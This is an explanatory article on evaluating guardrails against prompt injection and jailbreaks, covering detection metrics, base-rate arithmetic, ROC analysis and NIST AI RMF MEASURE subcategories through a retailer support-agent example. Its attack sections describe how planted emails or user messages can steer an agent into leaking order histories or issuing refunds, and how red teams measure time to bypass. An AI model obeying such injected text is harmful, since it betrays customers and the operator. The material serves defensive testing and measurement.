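# Measuring guardrail performance for LLM applications: metrics, benchmarks and the MEASURE function of the NIST AI RMF

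## What a guard does and how its errors are counted

A guard (or guardrail) is software that inspects a large language model's input or output text and allows, flags or blocks it. Companies use guards mainly to catch prompt injections and jailbreaks, two types of attack that require little more than carefully worded text. Evaluating a guard means counting two kinds of error, the attacks it lets through and the harmless requests it stops. Measurement, under the name MEASURE, is also one of the four functions of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

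A large language model (LLM) produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has received. An LLM application is software built around such a model. The developer writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions about its task and limits. The software then adds the user's message and often relevant documents it has fetched. If the software also lets the model call tools and take several steps on its own towards a goal, people call the application an agent.

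Suppose an online retailer has a customer-support assistant. Customers type questions into a chat window, and the assistant also reads the emails in the support inbox. It can look up orders, send replies and issue refunds. It handles 1,000,000 requests a day, and a guard inspects each one before the model receives it. One in 1,000 requests is an attack, and this share is called the base rate.

### The attacks

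NIST also maintains a reference vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. According to the NIST (2026) announcement, it released a draft of a new edition on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agents and uses "super intelligence" where NIST used to write "AI". The latest final edition is still *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (March 2025). Its glossary defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits how an application combines untrusted input with a prompt written by a more trusted party. That party is typically the developer, whose system prompt is placed in the same text as input from users and outsiders. The model receives data and instructions through one channel, so it can treat a sentence in an email as an instruction.

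In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer might type a message that makes the assistant ignore the retailer's refund policy and pay out. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker only needs to control something the model will read, which the glossary calls "resource control", and doesn't have to use the application. A stranger's email to the support inbox might make the assistant send somebody else's order history to an outside address, give customers false answers, or stop working. Vassilev and colleagues note that in many such cases the person harmed is the application's user.

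The same glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user that aims to get round restrictions on what the model may produce. In this case, the customer wants the retailer's assistant to write something that its rules forbid for everyone, such as malware, which has nothing to do with the refund policy. They use this assistant because it is the model they have access to.

The boundary between these terms has never been clear. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) objected that NIST's previous edition wrongly treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition's glossary classifies jailbreaks as attacks by the user, but its chapter on indirect injection lists jailbreaking among the techniques that outsiders use. Cisco says in *Evolving With Agentic Risk* that it merged the two categories in its own taxonomy because the distinction was hard to apply. Researchers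 would probably disagree about how to classify the hardest attacks. The same problem arises in the support inbox, where the sender of an email is often the customer the assistant is serving. The same sentence may therefore count as direct injection in the chat window and as indirect injection in the inbox.

Testers have little reason to expect a guard that catches one kind of attack to reliably catch the others. A jailbreak usually aims to produce content that is objectionable whoever asks for it, and a guard can look for that content. The text of an injection may be bland ("forward this to the following address") and objectionable only because of who wrote it and where it appeared. A detection figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which attacks the test included.

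Security people worry most about prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, again ranked it first on its list for LLM applications, as Coker (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

### The guards

Every guard has a position and a technique, but everyday names mix up the position ("output filter") with the technique ("classifier"). *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guards against jailbreaks, sorts guards separately by position (before the model runs, while it runs or after it has answered) and by technique (fixed rules, a trained classifier or another LLM).

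The crudest guards are lists of forbidden phrases and filters that measure how improbable a piece of text is. Wang and colleagues point out that the improbability filters work only against attacks that contain unreadable strings. Most current input guards are small classifiers, which developers train on examples of attacks and harmless text to score how closely new text resembles the attacks. One version of PromptGuard 2, a widely available classifier, has 86 million parameters. It is far smaller than the model it protects, so it adds little delay. In the setup that Shire and Kim (2026) studied in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for injection detectors, the classifier receives a single string of text, keeps no memory of earlier requests and gets no information back from the main model. It can therefore miss an attack spread over several messages, because each message may look harmless by itself.

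A second language model, called a judge, can do the same job. The developer gives it a description of what to look for, or fine-tunes it for the purpose, and passes it the user's input, the main model's output or both. Llama Guard is a well-known example. A judge can take in a whole conversation and apply a policy written in plain language, which a small classifier cannot do, but it costs more and takes longer. Because it is also a language model processing hostile text, it shares some of the weaknesses of the model it protects. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such detection systems are open to attack themselves and that their failures may be correlated with those of the main model.

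Other detectors work inside the main model. As an LLM processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and a detector can learn which patterns in them tend to accompany attacks. Unlike an outside classifier, such a detector can use the main model's own processing of the system prompt, the user's message and the fetched documents together. The extra computation can be small because the model computes the activations anyway. But a retailer that rents its model from a supplier over the internet normally gets back only text, so only the supplier could install this kind of detector.

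An output filter checks what the model has written before anyone receives it. The filter may be a classifier, a judge or a plain rule. To catch theft of the system prompt, for example, developers commonly compare the output with the prompt itself. An output filter can inspect the result of an attack, however the attacker disguised the request. For an agent, though, the output may be a tool call, such as one that issues a refund. A filter that examines only the final message to the customer will run after the refund has gone out, so the guard has to inspect the call before the software executes it.

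People often credit a guard's work to two other protections, or credit the guard with theirs. The first is the main model's own training. Developers train LLMs to refuse certain requests. These refusals are text that the model writes, and they depend on its weights, so the retailer loses them if it switches to a less careful model. A guard doesn't change the weights and can stay in place when the model is replaced. The second protection is a limit on what an agent may do. If the retailer's software blocks any refund above £50 without a human signature, that rule holds whether or not anybody has noticed an attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as designing the system on the assumption that the model can and will produce malicious output when malicious people have access to it. Such a rule has no detection rate because it detects nothing, but it may do more than the guard to limit the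 damage.

### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers return a score, typically between 0 and 1, where a higher number means a closer resemblance to an attack. A judge can also produce a score if the developer reads off the probability it assigns to the answer "unsafe". Someone then has to choose a threshold above which the guard flags the input. The same guard would flag an email that scores 0.62 if the threshold were 0.5, but let it through if the threshold were 0.7. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. Each threshold, together with the two error rates it produces, is called an operating point. A figure for a guard's performance describes only one operating point unless its publisher gives a whole curve.

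A threshold is meaningful only for the particular guard it was chosen for. Shire and Kim trained one type of classifier five times, changing only the random seed, and each time chose the threshold that did best on separate validation data. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. An organisation that copies a threshold from someone else's report, or keeps its old one after retraining, has little idea what error rates it will get.

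Once the threshold is fixed, every request in a test falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is labeled an attack or harmless and whether the guard flags it. The labels must come from a source other than the guard.

| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **Harmless request** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

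The usual metrics are ratios of these counts:

- Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of attacks that the guard flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that it flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of flagged requests that are attacks: TP / (TP + FP).
- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is the same as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

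Suppose a tester runs 100 attacks and 100 harmless requests through a guard, and it flags 90 of the attacks and 5 of the harmless requests. Recall is 90%, the FPR is 5%, precision is 90/95 or about 95%, and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.92. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so in a balanced test like this one, a guard that flags everything or almost nothing cannot have a high F1.

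F1, however, leaves out true negatives, so it does not directly measure how the guard treats harmless requests, which make up most traffic. Precision and F1 also change with the proportion of attacks in the test, even when the guard behaves identically on each kind of request. Recall and the FPR do not depend on that proportion, because each is calculated from a single row of the table.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in the system tested. It measures the application as a whole. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guard allows the exchange and the main model still produces the forbidden content. They separately report the share of attacks that get past the guard, which for an input guard is 1 minus recall. In the small test above, 10 of 100 attacks got past the guard. If the main model then refuses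 7 of them, the ASR is 3%, while the guard's miss rate is 10%. A reader who mistook the ASR for the miss rate would underestimate the miss rate by a factor of more than three. Shire and Kim instead count an attack as successful whenever the detector passes it, whatever the model does next, because they want to measure the detector alone.

### Who pays for each error

When the guard misses an attack, the harm falls on the retailer, which loses the refund, or on a customer whose order history is leaked. That customer may never have used the assistant. When the guard flags a harmless request, it inconveniences whoever sent it, and perhaps the employee who has to review the flagged messages. Some customers are more likely than others to have harmless requests flagged. Shire and Kim note that a detector may block legitimate requests that are about security or phrased as instructions. For example,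 a customer who forwards a suspicious email and asks whether it really came from the retailer has sent the guard text that closely resembles an attack. Flagging harmless inputs because they resemble attacks in wording or form is called over-defence.

A guard also has a smaller drawback that affects everybody, which is the time and memory it uses. Wang and colleagues measure the difference in average response time with and without the guard, and the extra GPU memory it uses. A guard that catches a few more attacks may not be worth having if every customer waits noticeably longer for an answer.

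The two errors also differ in what happens next. When a guard on the input wrongly blocks a request, the software returns a stock apology and the main model never receives the text, so no later step can correct the error. Shire and Kim contrast this with a refusal by the model itself, which a user can sometimes get past by rephrasing or which the model's later reasoning may correct. An attack that the guard misses still has to get past the model's trained refusals and any limits on its tools, but these defenses are less dependable than they appear because they tend to fail on the same attacks as the guard.

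This makes false positives hard to count from the application's own records. The log of a request that passed contains an answer and perhaps a tool call, so an investigator can see whether any harm resulted. The model produces nothing for a blocked request, so the log contains only the text and a score, and somebody has to read the request and decide whether it was an attack.

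## What the NIST MEASURE function asks for

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, buy or run AI systems. NIST developed it with companies and public bodies, in line with the AI work called for by the US National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and released version 1.0 in January 2023. NIST wrote it in general terms to fit every kind of AI system, so an organisation has to work out what each sentence means for a guard.

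The framework divides risk management into four functions. Under GOVERN, the retailer decides who is responsible for the support assistant and who may take it offline. Under MAP, it works out what could go wrong, who would be harmed and how much risk it will accept. Under MEASURE, it tests and monitors those risks, and under MANAGE, it acts on the results, for instance by changing the guard's threshold or withdrawing the assistant. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter with the official wording, most users would start with MAP once they have governance in place. MEASURE depends heavily on that earlier work, because a retailer will not measure indirect injection if it never noticed that its assistant reads emails from strangers.

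MEASURE has four categories containing 22 numbered subcategories, each a sentence or two describing something the organisation should have achieved. The *Measure* chapter of the Playbook, NIST's online companion to the framework, suggests actions for each subcategory. In the Core, NIST warns that the actions are not a checklist and lets organisations choose which subcategories to use.

None of the 22 subcategories mentions guards. They refer to "the AI system", which the retailer can read in two ways. A guard built from a classifier is itself an AI system, with its own recall and FPR. It is also a component of the assistant and a control on the assistant's risks. The Core's wording supports both readings, since MEASURE 2.4 covers a system's components and MEASURE 1.2 covers the effectiveness of existing controls.

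The retailer needs recall and the FPR to assess the guard alone, and the ASR with the guard on and off to assess it as a control. A careful retailer would collect both sets of numbers, because a guard with excellent recall may barely change the ASR if the main model already refuses the same attacks.

### Deciding what to measure

Under MEASURE 1.1, the organisation chooses metrics for the risks it found under MAP, starting with the most significant. The retailer would probably put leaked order histories and fraudulent refunds ahead of rude answers. In the Playbook, NIST suggests recording why the team chose each metric and which metrics it considered and rejected. With this record, a later reader can see, for example, that a team reporting F1 

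considered and dropped the FPR, and can ask why.

The organisation also has to record the risks it will not or cannot measure, and the Playbook adds that it should justify each omission. If the retailer's test set contains only single messages, its list might include attacks spread over several messages. It might also include attacks in languages none of its testers read. Without the list, readers of the results could easily assume that the guard had been tested against these attacks and had passed.

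Another suggestion under 1.1 is to define acceptable limits for the system's performance and plan what to do when it falls outside them. Such a limit could be a maximum FPR or a minimum recall, but the organisation has to supply the figure.

MEASURE 1.2 covers regular reassessment of both the metrics and the controls, which can fail separately. If the retailer gives its assistant a new tool for changing delivery addresses, the guard's recall on the old test set stays the same. But that test set contains no attacks aimed at the new tool, and a missed attack can now send a parcel to a thief, so the recall figure no longer covers the main risks even though the guard has not changed. The Playbook also suggests tracking how long it takes to respond to a fault and repair it. For a guard, that could mean the hours between discovering a successful bypass and deploying a fix.

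MEASURE 1.3 calls for these assessments to involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, or both. A company can satisfy it without using outside assessors. The Playbook suggests checking that testers have enough independence, standing and resources, and asking whether the testing process gives people an incentive to find problems. Both the manager who chose the guard and its supplier have reason to want it to pass, the supplier more so.

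The Playbook's explanation of MEASURE 1.3 describes current AI systems as brittle and says that they do not transfer well outside the environment they were trained in. NIST concludes that organisations will have to rely on local evaluations and continuous monitoring. It also recommends looking beyond averages for pockets of failure that could have serious consequences. For example, a guard might catch 95% of all test attacks but only 40% of those buried in long email threads. If most of the retailer's serious risk comes through the support inbox, the 40% figure matters more.

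### Testing the guard before launch

Suppose the retailer buys its guard from a supplier that advertises 99% recall. MEASURE 2.3 is the subcategory most relevant to that figure. It covers performance under conditions similar to those in deployment, and the Playbook lists the false positive rate, the false negative rate (1 minus recall) and latency (the delay before the guard returns its answer) among the things to measure.

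NIST specifies that these measurements should relate to "ground truth within the deployment context of use". Ground truth means the correct labels, so the retailer needs a sample of its own chats and emails in which someone has labelled each message as an attack or not. The supplier's 99% fits this description only if the supplier tested on similar messages. Labelling takes time and skilled people, which is probably one reason companies quote the supplier's figure instead.

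Even a good sample will differ from live traffic, and the Playbook suggests writing the differences down. The retailer's list might begin like this:

- Half of the messages in the test were attacks, whereas one in 1,000 live requests is an attack.
- The test messages were short and in English. Real emails include signatures, quoted replies and several languages.
- The testers ran the guard on an idle machine, so the latency figure does not apply to a busy afternoon.

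Each difference affects particular metrics. For example, the proportion of attacks changes precision but not recall, while the length of the messages may change both recall and the FPR. The Playbook says that a test on a dataset can only predict effects from an approximation of how people will use the system.

MEASURE 2.1 covers documenting the test sets, metrics and tools so that someone else can repeat the measurement. For a guard, the record has to include the threshold. Shire and Kim's thresholds varied so widely from one training run to the next that a recall figure without its threshold is close to useless. The Playbook suggests documenting decision thresholds, but under MEASURE 2.9, which is mainly about explaining how a model works. A team that skipped 2.9 because a security filter seemed to need no explaining would miss the suggestion.

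MEASURE 2.5 covers whether the system is valid and reliable, and how far its results generalize beyond the conditions in which it was developed. The Playbook distinguishes three forms of validity, all of which apply to guards.

Construct validity means that a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. Suppose every attack in a test set is a command and every harmless message is a question. A guard that had only learned to flag commands would score perfectly, and the report would call this prompt injection detection even though the test had measured how well the guard recognises commands. The guard would also flag customers who write "cancel my order".

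Internal validity means that nothing other than the guard explains the result. If fraudulent refunds fall by half in the month after the retailer installs its guard, but the retailer also began requiring a signature for refunds above £50 that month, the total doesn't show which change caused the drop. Comparing similar requests with the guard on and off would give better evidence of the guard's effect.

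External validity means the result holds outside the conditions in which the developers trained or tested the system. A guard trained on chat messages may do worse on emails, and one trained on last year's attacks may do worse on this year's. Under the Core, the organisation documents these limits, so a statement such as "tested on English chat messages of up to 500 words" belongs beside the recall figure.

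The Playbook also suggests reporting how much a result could vary by chance, for example with a confidence interval. In the small test described earlier, the guard caught 90 of 100 attacks and flagged 5 of 100 harmless requests. The 95% confidence interval is about 83% to 94% for its recall and about 2% to 11% for its FPR. A retailer that allows an FPR of at most 5% could not tell from this test whether the guard meets that limit.

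The last subcategory in this group, MEASURE 2.13, calls for evaluating the metrics and the testing process themselves. In the Playbook, NIST observes that people may oversimplify measurements, game them, or come to rely on them in unexpected ways. A security team whose manager rewards it for reducing false positives can raise the threshold and let more attacks through. If the retailer tracks only the FPR, its figures will improve while the assistant becomes less safe.

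### Attacks, breakdowns and unequal errors

The official text of MEASURE 2.7 says little more than that the organisation evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience. NIST's Playbook is more concrete, listing red-teaming, the rate of anomalous events, system downtime, incident response times and "time-to-bypass" as examples of security tests and metrics. Red-teaming means having people attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Time-to-bypass is the effort, in hours or attempts, they need to get past the guard. NIST doesn't give a procedure for measuring it.

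Time to bypass is a useful addition to recall because recall is measured on a fixed list of attacks, while real attackers can watch what happens and try again. A persistent attacker may need weeks or only ten minutes to get past a guard that catches 99% of the list, and the recall figure does not show which.

The Playbook also suggests using red-teaming to look for mismatches between claimed and actual performance. A red team that gets past the guard on 30 of 200 attempts has not disproved the supplier's claim of 99% recall, because red-teamers deliberately concentrate on whatever seems to be working. The retailer could make a fairer comparison by testing a specific claim. If the supplier says that the guard protects against malicious emails, and the red team finds that the guard never receives the body of a forwarded message, the claim is false whatever the percentages are.

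NIST distinguishes security from resilience, which is the ability to return to normal after something unexpected goes wrong. A guard will probably let an attack through eventually, so the retailer also needs to know how quickly its staff would notice, whether they could suspend refunds in the meantime and how long restoring normal service would take. The Playbook also suggests sharing information about attack patterns with incident databases and organisations that have similar systems, and auditing the security of third-party resources, which would include a purchased guard.

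NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), also known as the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1, is a July 2024 supplement that adapts the general framework to generative AI. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests actions under the existing functions. The actions under MEASURE 2.7 include choosing metrics for how effective security measures are and red-teaming for prompt injection, the attack that a retailer's guard is meant to stop.

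Two of the 12 risks bear directly on guards. One is information security, which includes a larger attack surface. The other is "value chain and component integration", which covers components whose suppliers have not been properly vetted or whose origins cannot be traced. If the retailer's supplier will not disclose the guard's training data, the retailer cannot check whether that data included the public test set it plans to use, and a high score might reflect memorization of the test.

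In the Profile, NIST also says that the wide range of users, inputs and outputs makes some known risks hard to estimate. It adds that estimating them is even harder because organisations can see little of the data behind the models, and because methods for measuring AI and its safety are "generally immature". Researchers have built many more tests for guards since NIST published that assessment in 2024, but the range of inputs will always be a difficulty, because a support inbox accepts any text that anyone sends.

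Under MEASURE 2.6, which covers safety, the system should be able to "fail safely" and its remaining risk should not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. If a guard crashes or takes too long to answer, the software can let requests through unchecked (failing open) or stop them all (failing closed). The retailer might reasonably fail open for questions about opening hours and fail closed for refunds. The Playbook suggests stress tests under high load and under conditions like those of past incidents or near misses. Recall does not measure this kind of failure, because a recall test includes only the answers that the guard returned.

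MEASURE 2.11 covers fairness and bias. The Playbook lists false positive and false negative rates among the quality metrics to consider, and recommends paying attention to small groups as well as large ones. It also suggests defining an acceptable difference between groups and what to do if the difference exceeds it. The Profile mentions differences in performance between languages, which are a plausible problem for a classifier trained mostly on English. An overall FPR of 5% could mean 20% for the tenth of customers who write in Polish and a little over 3% for everyone else. The retailer may not know much about its customers, but it can at least break down its error rates by the language of the message.

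The other subcategories in this part of MEASURE are less central, but a retailer would be unwise to skip them all. MEASURE 2.2 applies if employees or customers take part in the tests. MEASURE 2.8 covers transparency and accountability, and the Playbook suggests tracking how often people override the system, for example when staff release messages that the guard has blocked. MEASURE 2.10 covers privacy, which is relevant because a log of blocked messages contains customers' private correspondence. MEASURE 2.12 covers environmental effects, which would normally be worse for a judge than for a small classifier.

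### Measuring after launch

MEASURE 2.4 covers monitoring in production. NIST suggests comparing live metrics with those from testing, applying statistical tests to see whether the inputs have changed, and setting alerts. Live requests arrive without labels, so the retailer can see immediately that the guard flagged 2% of yesterday's messages, but not how many attacks it missed. To address this, the Playbook suggests checking outputs against new ground truth as it becomes available. This may take weeks, for example if a customer notices a stolen order only when the parcel fails to arrive.

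MEASURE 3.1 concerns tracking risks over time, including unanticipated ones. The Playbook's suggestions here include comparing the system with simpler models and with human performance. For a guard, the obvious simple alternative is a list of forbidden phrases. If the retailer's classifier catches hardly more attacks than a free list on the same sample, it may not be worth its price and the delay it adds.

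Under MEASURE 3.2, the organisation considers other ways of tracking risks that existing methods cannot measure well. The Playbook's examples include bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. A bounty may turn up a type of attack missing from all of the retailer's test sets, but it does not measure the guardrail's recall, since nobody knows how many people tried and gave up.

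MEASURE 3.3 covers ways for users to report problems and appeal against outcomes. Customers know whether their blocked messages were harmless, so their appeals could help assess blocked requests that are hard to judge from the application's own records. But appeals undercount wrongly blocked messages because many customers will give up or telephone instead. A low number of appeals may only mean that the link was hard to find. Perhaps for this reason, the Playbook suggests measuring how many people take part and how many know the process exists, as well as the type, rate and results of appeals.

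The fourth category of MEASURE covers feedback on the measurements. Under 4.1 and 4.2, the organisation consults domain experts and users about its methods and results. The retailer's support staff read the inbox every day, so they would probably spot an unrealistic test message faster than a security engineer.

Under 4.3, the organisation identifies and documents measurable improvements and declines in performance. The Playbook suggests establishing baseline values, then recording how each change is expected to affect performance. For example, before the retailer lowers its threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, it could write down how many more attacks and harmless messages it expects to flag. If the outcome differs greatly from the prediction, either live traffic is unlike the test set or the team does not understand its guard as well as it thought.

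### A file for the support assistant

The table below shows documentation the retailer could give an assessor for these subcategories. NIST does not prescribe any of these entries, and the 0.5% limit is invented.

| Subcategory | Number or record for the support assistant's guard |
|---|---|
| **1.1** Choice of metrics | Risks in order of importance; a limit for each metric, dated before the test (such as an FPR of at most 0.5%); unmeasured risks, with reasons |
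| **1.2** Reassessment | Date and outcome of the last review; median hours from discovery of a bypass to a working fix |
| **1.3** Independence | Each assessor's name and employer, and any part they had in building or choosing the guard |
| **2.1** Test records | Guard version, threshold, test set, date and labelling instructions |
| **2.3** Performance in context | FPR, false negative rate and added delay on a labelled sample of the retailer's own chats and emails; differences between the sample and live traffic |
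| **2.4** Monitoring | Daily share of requests flagged, next to the share expected from testing; alert limits |
| **2.5** Validity | Confidence intervals for both error rates; languages, message lengths and channels that the test covered |
| **2.6** Safe failure | Results of disabling the guard at peak load: which requests pass, which stop, and how long staff take to notice |
| **2.7** Security | ASR with the guard on and off; time to bypass through chat and through email; the supplier's claims next to the red team's findings |
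| **2.11** Fairness | Both error rates by language of the message; the largest acceptable gap |
| **2.13** Quality of the metrics | Decision to keep, change or drop each metric, and any incidents that it failed to reveal |
| **3.1** Tracking risks | Error rates of a phrase list and of human reviewers on the same sample; new types of attack since the last report |
| **3.2** Hard-to-measure risks | Number and severity of bypasses that outsiders reported; the person responsible for following up |
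| **3.3** Appeals | Appeals per 1,000 blocked requests; share upheld; share of blocked customers who saw the appeal link |
| **4.3** Improvement or decline | Error rates before and after each change, next to the team's prediction |

Some entries take much more work than others. Someone with access to the right documents could complete 1.3 and 2.1 in an afternoon. Entry 2.3 requires thousands of labelled messages to give precise error rates, and 2.7 requires skilled people with time to attack the assistant. An organisation under pressure will be tempted to do the easier entries first and perhaps to stop there.

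### The missing pass marks

The obvious criticism of MEASURE is that an organisation can satisfy it without having an effective guard. None of its 22 subcategories sets a minimum score for a guard, and 14 of them use the word "documented". MEASURE 2.6 requires that the remaining risk not exceed the organisation's tolerance, but the organisation determines that tolerance itself under MAP 1.5. A retailer could find that its guard catches only 20% of attacks, record the result and declare the risk tolerable, and it would still have evaluated and documented its security, as MEASURE 2.7 says. It could also leave out 2.7, since users may select among the subcategories.

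Acceptable error depends on context, so no single figure would suit every application. An assistant that only answers questions about opening hours can tolerate a weak guard, because a successful attack achieves little. One that issues refunds without human approval needs a better guard or tighter limits on refunds. A high FPR might be a nuisance for a shop but dangerous for a service that handles urgent medical questions.

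A universal figure would also be easy to evade. If NIST required 95% recall without specifying the attacks, suppliers could test against easy ones. If it did specify them, developers could train their guards on that list, and the figure would soon no longer reflect how guards handle other attacks. A published list would also go out of date as attackers changed their methods.

This argument justifies leaving out the number better than it justifies making everything else optional. NIST could have let each organisation choose its own limit and still required it to set that limit before seeing the results, have someone independent run the test, and include attackers who adapt. The Playbook partly covers this with suggestions about acceptable limits, separate testing teams and red-teaming. An organisation that takes these suggestions seriously will learn a lot about its guard, but one that wants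 reassuring paperwork can ignore them.

A company's statement that it follows the AI RMF is therefore very weak evidence of how well its guard works. A customer or auditor would do better to ask for the records under 2.3 and 2.7 and the date the company set its limits. Others can also set the pass mark that NIST left out. For instance, the retailer's contract with its supplier could set a maximum FPR on an agreed sample of support messages and entitle the retailer to a refund if the guard exceeds it.

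### Where the text stands

Version 1.0 is still the latest final edition, but on 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) announced a draft of its successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, and invited public comment. The graphic with the announcement lists the same four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST plans to update the Playbook after revising the framework. Organisations that file their evidence by subcategory should record that they are using version 1.0 numbering, in case the final edition of 2.0 changes it.

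Other NIST documents deal more specifically with testing. One is the draft TEVV-Athlon framework (NIST AI 200-2) of August 2026. TEVV is NIST's abbreviation for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST AI 800-2 gives guidance on automated benchmark evaluation, in which software runs a system through a fixed set of test items and scores the results. For a guard, these tests belong mainly under MEASURE 2.1 and 2.3. NIST AI 800-4 covers monitoring.

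"SI" in the new title stands for "super intelligence", a change that comes from the White House. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump issued an executive order in September 2026 directing all executive departments and agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". Some agencies still use "AI". Hendrix (2026) described in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* how the Homeland Security secretary corrected a reporter who had said "AI" during a briefing on a nationwide halt to flights.

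The new name could mislead readers because, as Giella notes, "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The government uses the term in place of "AI", so even a small classifier that screens a retailer's emails now falls under "super intelligence". Anyone looking for NIST's guidance on guards will have to search under both names.

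## What the arithmetic of detection rates shows

Suppose the retailer's guard has a recall of 95% and an FPR of 1%. Of the day's 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 are attacks and 999,000 are harmless. The guard flags 950 of the attacks and 9,990 of the harmless requests. Its precision is therefore 950 / 10,940, or about 9%, which means ten or eleven harmless requests are flagged for every attack. At a minute per request, staff would need about 182 hours to review everything flagged in one day.

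The same guard looks excellent on a balanced test set. It flags 95 of 100 attacks and 1 of 100 harmless requests, which gives a precision of 99% and an F1 of about 0.97. A second guard, with a recall of 80% and an FPR of 0.1%, gets an F1 of only 0.89 on the same test. In live use, the second guard raises 800 true alarms and 999 false ones a day, so its precision is about 44%. Compared with the first guard, it misses 150 more attacks a day but raises 8,991 fewer false alarms. The retailer might reasonably prefer either guard, but a buyer who compared only F1 scores would pick the first and miss this trade-off.

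### Precision and the base rate

If b is the base rate, then:

precision = (b × recall) / (b × recall + (1 − b) × FPR)

The formula assumes that the guard's recall and FPR are the same in live use as in the test. Under that assumption, the two guards have these precisions:

| Share of requests that are attacks | Recall 95%, FPR 1% | Recall 80%, FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
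| 1 in 100 | 49% | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 7% |

When attacks are rare, improving recall hardly helps precision. If the first guard caught every attack, its precision would rise from 8.7% to 9.1%. If it instead cut its FPR to a tenth, precision would rise to 49%.

Few published tests use base rates close to those in the lower rows of this table. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that check an agent's tool-call record for signs of hijacking. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One classifier they trained had a recall of 77% and an FPR of 19%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. Shire and Kim made the same calculation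 for a classifier with a precision of 0.893 when one input in ten was an attack. At the retailer's base rate of one in 1,000, its precision would be 0.070.

The kind of harmless traffic also affects precision. In the test by Abbasi and colleagues, the classifier flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they all resembled attacks. A single FPR is an average over the mixture of harmless sessions the testers collected, and a retailer whose customers often forward suspicious emails has a different mixture from one whose customers mostly ask about delivery times.

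The FPR also depends on what the testers counted. Some guards split a long document into short windows of text and flag the whole document if any window looks like an attack. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that a guard that wrongly flags 1% of windows would wrongly flag 98% of 2,000-word documents with 402 windows each, treating the windows as independent. Overlapping windows tend to produce the same errors, so the true share is probably lower. Under the same assumption, the guard could wrongly flag only about one window in 40,000 to keep the FPR for whole documents at 1%. The retailer therefore can't apply an FPR measured on short chat messages to long emails.

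### The ROC curve and the area under it

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a guard's performance at every threshold instead of just one. Testers lower the threshold from the highest score to the lowest and plot recall on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the guard flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A good guard's curve climbs steeply at the left edge.

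The area under this curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate or the choice of threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing guards.

AUROC gives equal weight to every part of the FPR axis, including rates too high for the retailer to use. At an FPR of 30%, for example, the retailer would reject 300,000 harmless requests a day. The range it might use, from 0 to 1%, is one hundredth of the axis and contributes at most 0.01 to the area under the curve. A guard that caught no attacks at any FPR up to 1%, and all of them above that, would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

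*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) treats ranking quality and decision quality separately. AUROC measures ranking quality. To measure decision quality, testers can fix the FPR at a rate acceptable for the product and report the recall at that rate.

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) were early advocates of judging injection detectors this way. They argued that because harmless traffic far outweighs attacks, a detector needs an extremely low FPR to be deployable. They doubted that any model provider would want a detector that wrongly blocked 3% of harmless use, roughly the rate of Meta's PromptGuard at its default threshold on their benchmark. They therefore measured recall at FPRs from 1% down to 0.05%, using about 24,000 test inputs. The table gives some of their results for two existing detectors and for versions of their own detector built on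 different base models.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| PromptShield on FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| PromptShield on DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield on FLAN-T5-large | 0.985 | 55.6% | 40.6% |
| PromptShield on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

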